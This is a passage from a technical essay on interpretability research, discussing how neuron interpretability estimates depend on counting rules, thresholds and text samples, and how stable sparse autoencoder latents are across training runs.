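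Under superposition, no rotation has enough axes for all the features, and a rotation test cannot compare neurons with the larger dictionaries that SAEs learn. Researchers therefore have to score those dictionaries directly, and the results so far are mixed. SAE latents scored higher than neurons on how well descriptions fit them, but Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about the same size as circuits made of latents.

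## How far scores move when the neurons are held fixed

Researchers who agree to score neurons can still get very different numbers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and cites both results, now estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

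All three results are about neurons, so a rotation or a learned dictionary can't explain the difference. In the score S(N; ℓ, D, X, E, T, τ), the decomposition D stayed almost the same while nearly everything else changed.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The three figures measure different things. A median of 0 implies that at least half of the neurons got the lowest rating, but the rest could have scored much higher. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that passed a threshold, and the 90% is the share of poles with one main job, "often with small related offshoots". Still, the outlook has changed. Bricken and colleagues wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and Cammarata now argues the opposite.

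Some of the difference may come from the models. A network with a single MLP layer can't build a concept over several steps, so its neurons may really be harder to describe than those of a model with dozens of layers. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that the network matters, because when Cammarata retrained the original design and looked again with better tools, its deep layers were still messy.

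The tools also changed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Fixing the tool improves the neuron's score without changing the neuron.

*NeuronScope* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it compares ways of describing neurons in the same models. Its method splits what a neuron responds to into several components, describes each one, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's activations. In three open models, these descriptions correlated more closely with the real activations than descriptions written in one pass. But the neurons remain just as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to French and to dogs can have a very accurate two-part description and still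 fail a test that requires each neuron to respond to only one concept.

The unit of counting also changed slightly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because its activation never falls below zero. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

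The percentage depends on whether raters judge poles or whole neurons. Suppose 100 neurons have two poles each, and 180 of the 200 poles each respond mainly to one thing. If the other 20 poles belong to 20 different neurons, 80 neurons have two poles that meet this standard; if they belong to only ten neurons, 90 do. Even in those neurons, the two poles may respond to unrelated things, so a rater who wanted one description for the whole neuron could in principle reject all 100.

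Counting poles separately makes sense because positive and negative activations push the next layers in opposite directions, so the network can process them differently. But when the 90% is compared with an older figure for whole neurons, part of the rise probably comes from this change in counting.

### Weak activations and what counts as one thing

Most neurons respond strongly to a few inputs and weakly to many more. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Whether these neurons count as having a single function depends on how weak a response the analyst includes.

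Suppose the Titanic neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample (the numbers here are invented). The text is about the Titanic on 40 of them, with activations between 8 and 10. It is about other voyages on 160, with activations between 3 and 4, and about old technology on 800, with activations below 2.

| Which activations count | Tokens | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| at least half the maximum | 40 | the Titanic |
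| the strongest 10% | 100 | the Titanic (40) and other voyages (60) |
| all | 1,000 | mostly old technology |

The first two rules could both be described as "look only at strong activations", but under one the neuron has a single subject, and under the other it is more often about other ships. Percentiles are the more common choice today. Cammarata thinks this is because they are easier to think about, and would rather trust each neuron's own range of activation than apply one standard to all of them. That may be better for studying a single neuron, but it makes a percentage over many neurons harder to interpret, because each neuron may be judged by a different standard.

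The estimate also depends on what counts as "one thing". If neurons with two related jobs counted as clean, the estimate for Qwen3-32B would rise from about 90% to about 97%. An analyst also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one subject or two. Cammarata thinks this question matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters much more.

In a footnote to the estimate, Cammarata warns that the figure "varies depending on how you set the threshold for counting weak activations", and also with the neuron's depth and what the analyst counts as one thing. Cammarata gave a number mainly because early reviewers of the essay "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

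The 90% is an estimate under one set of rules, and those rules are more lenient than the 2023 rules in at least one respect, since they count poles separately. It is still unclear how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from the rules. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL, once with whole neurons and once with poles, would do much to separate the two effects.

### Modes and tests of descriptions

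Tigges and colleagues give a reason for ignoring weak activations that is based on the network's behavior rather than an analyst's preferences. They found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the network makes little use of weak activations, leaving them out of a description is more justified than it first appears.

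They also define "one thing" more precisely, by the neuron's role in the computation. For each activation, they treat the components that drive it and use its output as a subcircuit, then group similar subcircuits into clusters called modes. Two texts about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either one mode or several modes, one of which accounted for nearly all of the causal effect.

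The second group's work again shows that the counting rule matters. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Counting modes gives the neuron two jobs, while weighting them by their effect may give it one. The number of modes also depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to fall into one cluster, just as the number of subjects depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Counting modes is still an improvement on counting subjects, because it divides a measured computation rather than the analyst's impression of some texts.

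Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write its description. In one of several tests, the judge model used these descriptions to reach the 95% accuracy against random text mentioned earlier.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. For the Titanic neuron, a vague description such as "ships" would be enough to reject recipes, football reports and almost everything else in a random sample. Telling the Titanic from other ships would be harder. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 in which it doesn't, so only about 2% of the passages it picked would be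 correct.

The second test is more demanding. The researchers remove a neuron's activations, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model has guessed token by token from the description. In the range of strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing the neuron added 0.10 to the loss and the best possible repair could recover 0.08, guesses of this quality would recover about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. A description has to be specific to do this well, because guessing activations too often or too strongly causes new errors.

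In another test, a model used a neuron's description to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of these texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the examples used to write them. However, the test shows only that the described content is enough to make a neuron fire. If a description says that a neuron responds to the Titanic, it would pass just as easily if the neuron also responded to something unrelated.

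The results therefore best support the modest claim that short descriptions capture most of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues themselves found that the stronger the firing, the more precisely they could describe it. A scorer who sampled activations evenly from the whole range would mostly test the descriptions where they are weakest.

### Reading what a neuron writes

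Up to this point, a neuron's meaning has mostly been the set of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap look instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed output vector w, which is one column of the MLP's second matrix. When the neuron has activation a, it adds

$$a \cdot w$$

to the stream. The inputs that activate it can be as varied as you like, but it can only ever write along one line, in the direction of w when a is positive and of −w when a is negative. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call the neuron a "context-gated steering vector", since adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is also how researchers steer its behaviour.

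Their best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". The name doesn't appear in the automated description of when the neuron fires.

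The sign also matters in this example. The MLP is gated, and whenever this neuron's gate is open, it multiplies a negative number, so the neuron always adds a vector in the direction of −w. An analyst who interpreted w would be reading the opposite direction.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show how many neurons have only one meaning, because a neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still write only one concept each time, as the John neuron does. It could also write one concept with w and another with −w without ever writing both at once. The 1% isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90% either, since it is a share of sampled cases and the 90% is a share of poles.

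The result does bear on superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. If a network stored two unrelated features in one neuron, w would have to serve both. The neuron would add some of each whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such mixtures, which is better evidence against this kind of sharing than a coherent list of top inputs would be.

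How good the evidence is depends on the method for reading w. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other Anthropic researchers introduced earlier in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how it works. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ carries through the later layers and alters the final one. To a first approximation, a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the size of this effect. The average of this matrix over many prompts and positions is J_ℓ. Multiplying by the head matrix W_U gives one number per token:

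$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

The highest-scoring tokens serve as the interpretation of the neuron. For the John neuron, the analyst would replace w with −w.

The lens can only return single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts that take several words to name. It is also noisy in early layers, and in the last layers it shows little beyond what the model is about to output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worked best between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. If the same range holds for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the John neuron falls inside it, but many other neurons don't.

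The lens also uses the same averaged J_ℓ for every prompt, so it gives w the same reading in every context. If later layers used the neuron's output differently for software and for scripture, the lens would not show the difference. Tigges and colleagues' modes are better suited to finding such cases because they include what happens to the output afterwards.

Readings also change as the lens improves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. So judging neurons by their outputs replaces the choice of input texts with the choice of lens as a source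 of disagreement.

These readings are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons chosen this way probably wouldn't do so well if the readings were mostly wrong.

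A neuron can also have a clear input description but a meaningless output reading, for example if it fires only on legal contracts but writes something no single token expresses. With the same network and basis, the percentage of neurons counted as interpretable would be lowest if a neuron had to pass both the input and output tests, and highest if passing either were enough.

### The same neuron on different texts

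Changing the sample of text can change a neuron's apparent meaning, even when the analyst keeps everything else the same. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a unit in each of four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering set, other Wikipedia text, and novels.

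On Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering set, it picked out sentences that begin with a date and report an event. In the novels, its top sentences were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had a clear and confident description of the unit, but that description would have depended on the collection. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

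Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for units, but in only 14% of lists of randomly drawn sentences, so the patterns were not just wishful thinking. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where sentences with similar content lie close together and each collection occupies its own region. The top sentences within a region are therefore alike whatever direction the analyst picks, as with the clusters of digit images.

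The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not neurons in the sense used here. Such coordinates have a much less special status in the architecture than MLP neurons do, and random directions did just as well, with patterns in 82% of their lists. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting top examples but only weak evidence about MLP neurons.

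Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations in one collection of texts with the ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top activation in one collection was stronger than every top activation in the other, so the analyst of the weaker collection was describing activations that would look moderate in a larger sample. Pooling the texts before choosing top examples would remove many of the conflicting patterns, but only by excluding the weaker ones.

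Some meaning did carry over between the two collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a unit's axis for 27% of word-unit pairs in the novels and 23% in the question-answering set. About 6% of pairs moved steadily in the same direction in both, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance if the collections had nothing in common.

Neurons that predict a particular next token may be less vulnerable to a change of text sample. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that such a neuron is likely to promote its token whatever the context. The top prompts in that study came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, so consistent behaviour across them is stronger evidence. But the study examined neurons only near their maximum activation, and it didn't establish whether some neurons reach that maximum in just one kind of text. Output readings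 have a similar advantage, because w is part of the weights and doesn't change with the sample. However, the J-lens average depends on the prompts, so this reading is not completely independent of the text.

The concern returned after the Goodfire papers. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents lie behind the results on Qwen. The blog post argues that interpretability is supposed to warn us about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text are not enough. It proposes testing them on:

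- patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt;
- gibberish;
- tokens known to cause strange behaviour;
- system prompts and similar documents that training has given special weight;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The post also suggests that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard is sensible, and high detection accuracy doesn't meet it. But the post contains no measurements, so it gives no reason to expect any particular drop in the scores. Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote texts to activate neurons. These texts go beyond the original corpus, but the agents aimed them at what the descriptions already covered.

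### Objections to the 90%

Other researchers doubted that Cammarata's estimate means as much as readers thought. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes several reactions that *MIT Technology Review* collected in October 2026. Chris Potts, who had called the essay little more than a hunch, added that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly, and objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

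Potts's first objection is somewhat weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks later. Those tests may have limits, but they are more than a hunch. Nanda's complaint about "readable" is harder to answer with data, because it concerns the same thresholds that Cammarata admits are a matter of choice.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because the first is a guess at how much of a model's workings researchers understand, and the second is the share of its parts with one main job. An analyst could know what each part does and still not know how the parts together produce the model's behavior. This is true even of small computations. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. If Cammarata's percentages applied to those neurons, about 10 would lack a single main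 job and 2 to 4 would be unexplained, and the analyst would still have to work out how the other 90 interact.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Shone and Dunlap partly answer that question for factual knowledge. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Being able to interpret these neurons individually makes the combination easier to study but doesn't yet explain how the model combines them.

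## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

Analysts who study a layer's neurons start from the same list, even if they describe the neurons differently, but analysts who each train an SAE on the layer may get different lists of latents. On the hidden-feature view, changing only the seed should change nothing except the order of the latents. Researchers can check this by training the same SAE with different seeds and comparing the dictionaries.

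### Pairing latents that have no order

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match latents across dictionaries by direction. They measure the similarity of two latents as the cosine of the angle between their decoder vectors, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose two runs produce three latents each, with these cosines:

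| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Of the six possible pairings, the best matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its total similarity is 2.00, an average of 0.67 per pair, and the next best pairing totals 1.75. Researchers usually call a latent shared if its similarity is at least 0.7, so only A1 is shared.

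A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbor, even if another latent has the same match. A2 is then matched to B1 at 0.80, and two of the three latents are shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched latents on real dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They match latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Because the encoder vector largely determines when a latent fires, this rule excludes most pairs that have similar decoder vectors but fire on different inputs.

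### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more latents fire at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer.

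Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared latents also had good ones. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. An average interpretability score would not reveal this mismatch, because two dictionaries can score equally well with largely different latents.

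Gerasimov and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training shrank the unstable group at first, but it leveled off at about 8% of the dictionary by 10 billion tokens.

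The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. Because they fire less often than stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent they removed in a parallel test. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and GPT-2's predictions got only slightly worse when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

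Many unstable latents responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The instability is therefore less worrying for someone who wants to understand a model's typical behavior. This finding is less reassuring for safety work, because these tests average over ordinary web text, and a latent for a rare but dangerous behavior would hardly affect the average.

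### Why the figures differ

The 75% and 42% figures are comparable because the average reappearance rate is also the share of latents a typical second run would match. But the studies used different models, sites, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

The model and the dictionary size probably don't explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M, and at each of the three layers they tested, more than half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Those SAEs were trained on the residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose's reconstructed the output of an MLP layer. Paulo and Belrose found that residual stream latents overlapped less than MLP latents in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, so this difference can raise or lower the figure. They also required the encoder vectors to match, which may account for much of the remaining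 gap, but neither study isolates the effect of that requirement.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also found high agreement on Pythia 160M's residual stream when they compared only decoder vectors, with an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so this figure is closer to what researchers can achieve than to what they would get by default. Agreement rose with how often a latent fired, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

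Larger dictionaries can be more or less stable, depending on the layer. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size on Pythia from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7.

### What a cosine of 0.7 guarantees

Two latents can point in similar directions and still affect a model's output differently. Li (2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another training run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

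The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, which supports Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. But between 11% and 41% of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 still failed.

A formula from the same paper shows why 0.7 is a lenient threshold. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ the similarity of the two latents' activations across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The relative squared difference between what the two latents add to the layer is

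$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If both latents always fire together and equally strongly, ρ and r are both 1 and the difference is 2 − 2c. At c = 0.7 this is 0.6, more than twice Li's limit of 0.25. The difference is below the limit only if c is above 0.875.

Li's SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not hold for language models with far more training data, but the formula doesn't depend on the model. Two latents that count as shared may have the same short description and still be poor substitutes for each other in an experiment.

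### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues have evidence that unstable latents are often different ways of describing something that every run finds, rather than noise from training.

They first estimated that the unstable latents' decoder vectors effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors. A classifier trained on one run worked almost as well on another, so the unstable latents of different runs lie in similar parts of the space. Finally, they found that the main directions among one run's unstable latents covered nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as the other run's own main directions did.

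Individual latents therefore change from run to run, while the subspace they lie in stays much the same. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training often finds a different set of directions for the same subspace. However, 450 to 500 dimensions is well over half of the space, so runs would overlap somewhat by chance.

To check that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, they built a synthetic example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true features poorly, but the runs agreed on the plane itself much more than expected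 by chance.

Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so an SAE can rebuild the same point from different combinations of them. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries does not cover such cases.

The researchers generated the data from all 100 features, so the 20 in the plane were as real as the other 80. A latent's failure to reappear therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks definite features there. Gerasimov and colleagues could recover some of the 20 by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, but they had to know how many features to look for. They caution that the example doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

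Training runs can also disagree because an SAE has more latents than there are features to find. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average cosine between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the average between the full dictionaries from two runs was only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the true features, and the runs differed mainly in how they used the spare latents. A researcher who saw only the 0.77 would underestimate how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

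### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts occupy several dimensions, such as the days of the week and the months, which language models arrange in circles. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle. One SAE has latents that point at January, May and September, and another has latents that point at March, July and November. Either SAE can represent any month by combining its directions. In the first SAE, for example, March is the sum of the January and May directions.

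Rotating the first dictionary by two months gives the second. The same rotation maps the circle of months onto itself, so if all months are equally common, both dictionaries have the same training loss. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Matching latents with the Hungarian algorithm would therefore find none shared between the runs, although both dictionaries represent the same circle.

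In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose this as a general explanation for unstable dictionaries. They found curved arrangements for days, colors, temperatures and years in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation vector along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes. SAEs spread each concept over more latents than it has dimensions, and individual latents often covered only part of it. Among the latents for years, some followed the last digit, firing on every tenth year, while others followed the decade.

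These experiments show how SAEs divide curved concepts. The link between this division and instability across training runs rests mainly on a geometric argument, although it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that whole subspaces recur.

The months example supports pluralism about latents, since two different dictionaries are equally good by the standard used to train them. It doesn't support instrumentalism, because both dictionaries would be wrong if the months lay on a straight line. Someone who believes in hidden features can reply that the feature is the circle, and that SAEs cut it into arbitrary pieces. But interpretability scores computed one latent at a time still measure those pieces, not the circle.

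### Methods that make runs agree

Agreement between runs has practical value. As Song and colleagues point out, researchers could reuse their descriptions instead of starting again after every training run. The simplest way to get more agreement may be an older design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs with about the same number of active latents, but they rebuilt the activations less well:

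| SAE | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| TopK | 52% | 10% | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 72% | 3% | 0.876 |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1-trained SAEs more stable, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. The disagreement may be partly due to different numbers of dead latents, which never fire. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had more latents that rarely fired, and these lowered its average stability.

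HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Gerasimov and colleagues review, order the latents in the dictionary. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, and so does each longer list that includes them. This ordering improves agreement between training runs because the latents are no longer interchangeable.

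A penalty on large weights also makes SAEs from different training runs share a larger fraction of their features, but it leaves fewer live latents. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added this penalty to TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the improvement in the percentage came from the smaller total. This is a good reason to report the share of dead latents along with stability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises.

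Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its average interpretability score was slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82). During this training, some latents drifted toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction.

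### Whether enforced agreement is evidence of truth

The most striking gain in stability came from archetypal SAEs, introduced in *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Each decoder vector must be close to a weighted average of representative activation vectors, which the researchers get by clustering the activations and averaging each cluster. On DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was almost as good.

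But every run started from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the decoder vectors were identical before training began, so the final agreement may only show that training didn't move them far. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary and got these average matched cosines:

| SAE | Start | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
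| ordinary TopK | random | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| archetypal | same in every run | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| ordinary TopK | same in every run | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung instead gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia, the runs moved closer together, but more slowly than ordinary TopK runs. These were small experiments without a search for better settings, and the images all showed rabbits, but they are strong evidence that the shared start caused most of the reported stability.

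A shared offset can also inflate cosine similarities. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but point in opposite directions once we subtract their average, (10, 0). Brzozowski and Chung report that the public code for archetypal SAEs leaves out this subtraction.

The same problem can affect comparisons across layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Some of the similarity that other researchers found between SAEs on neighboring layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

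How much agreement tells us about a latent depends on how likely the runs would be to agree if the latent matched no feature of the network:

$$\frac{P(\text{runs agree} \mid \text{latent matches a feature})}{P(\text{runs agree} \mid \text{latent matches no feature})}$$

If this ratio is 1, agreement between runs is no evidence. The ratio is 1 when every run uses the same seed, because identical runs agree on every latent, right or wrong. A shared starting dictionary also brings the ratio closer to 1.

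Agreement between training runs is more informative when the runs start independently, but independent starts don't remove a bias that all the runs share. In the nested French-and-dog example, the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the wrong latents. Shared errors like this could partly explain why SAEs with ReLU and L1 are highly stable. Agreement may also come from patterns in the text, and researchers can check for this with random networks.

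An object-detection test supports archetypal SAEs better than their stability does. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, passed them through vision models and trained SAEs with one latent per type of object. Using the best latent and threshold for each object, archetypal SAEs detected whether it was present with about 95% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK SAEs and 77% for clustering alone. The researchers knew which objects were in each collage, so agreement between runs could not produce this result. But the test compares the latents with the objects in the images, and DINOv2 may represent those objects in some other way.

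## Whether the number of features settles as the dictionary grows

Suppose 80% of an SAE's latents have good descriptions, whatever the dictionary size. An SAE with 16,384 latents then has about 13,100 interpretable ones, and an SAE with 131,072 has about 104,900. Both SAEs describe the same network layer, so at most one of these numbers can be the number of interpretable features in that layer.

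Percentages can also mislead, because a larger dictionary can have a smaller share of specialized latents without having fewer of them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reported that a smaller share of latents passed the tests for specialized roles in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 9B, but the Llama SAE was twice as large. If each SAE had 4,000 such latents, they would make up 24% of Gemma's 16,384 latents and 12% of Llama's 32,768. A larger dictionary may also split one role among several latents, each too weak to pass the tests alone.

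Researchers who believe in hidden features expect the number of useful latents to stop growing once the dictionary has room for every feature. To test this, they must find out what the extra latents in a larger SAE add.

### New latents and split latents

The base64 example comes from Bricken and colleagues (2023). Their larger SAE had one latent for letters, one for digits, and a third for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This feature splitting adds two latents, although the smaller SAE already responded to the same passages.

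In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that their larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A rising count can therefore mean finer divisions of features already found, features that were missed before, or both.

Splitting is sometimes harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. An analyst can combine them into a single detector for the letter. More is lost when a general concept disappears from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks. Each has a clear description, but an analyst could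 not tell from the list whether the model also treats them as one group.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to tell new latents from ones that repeat information a smaller SAE already has. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE for the same layer and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE is now adding the same information twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

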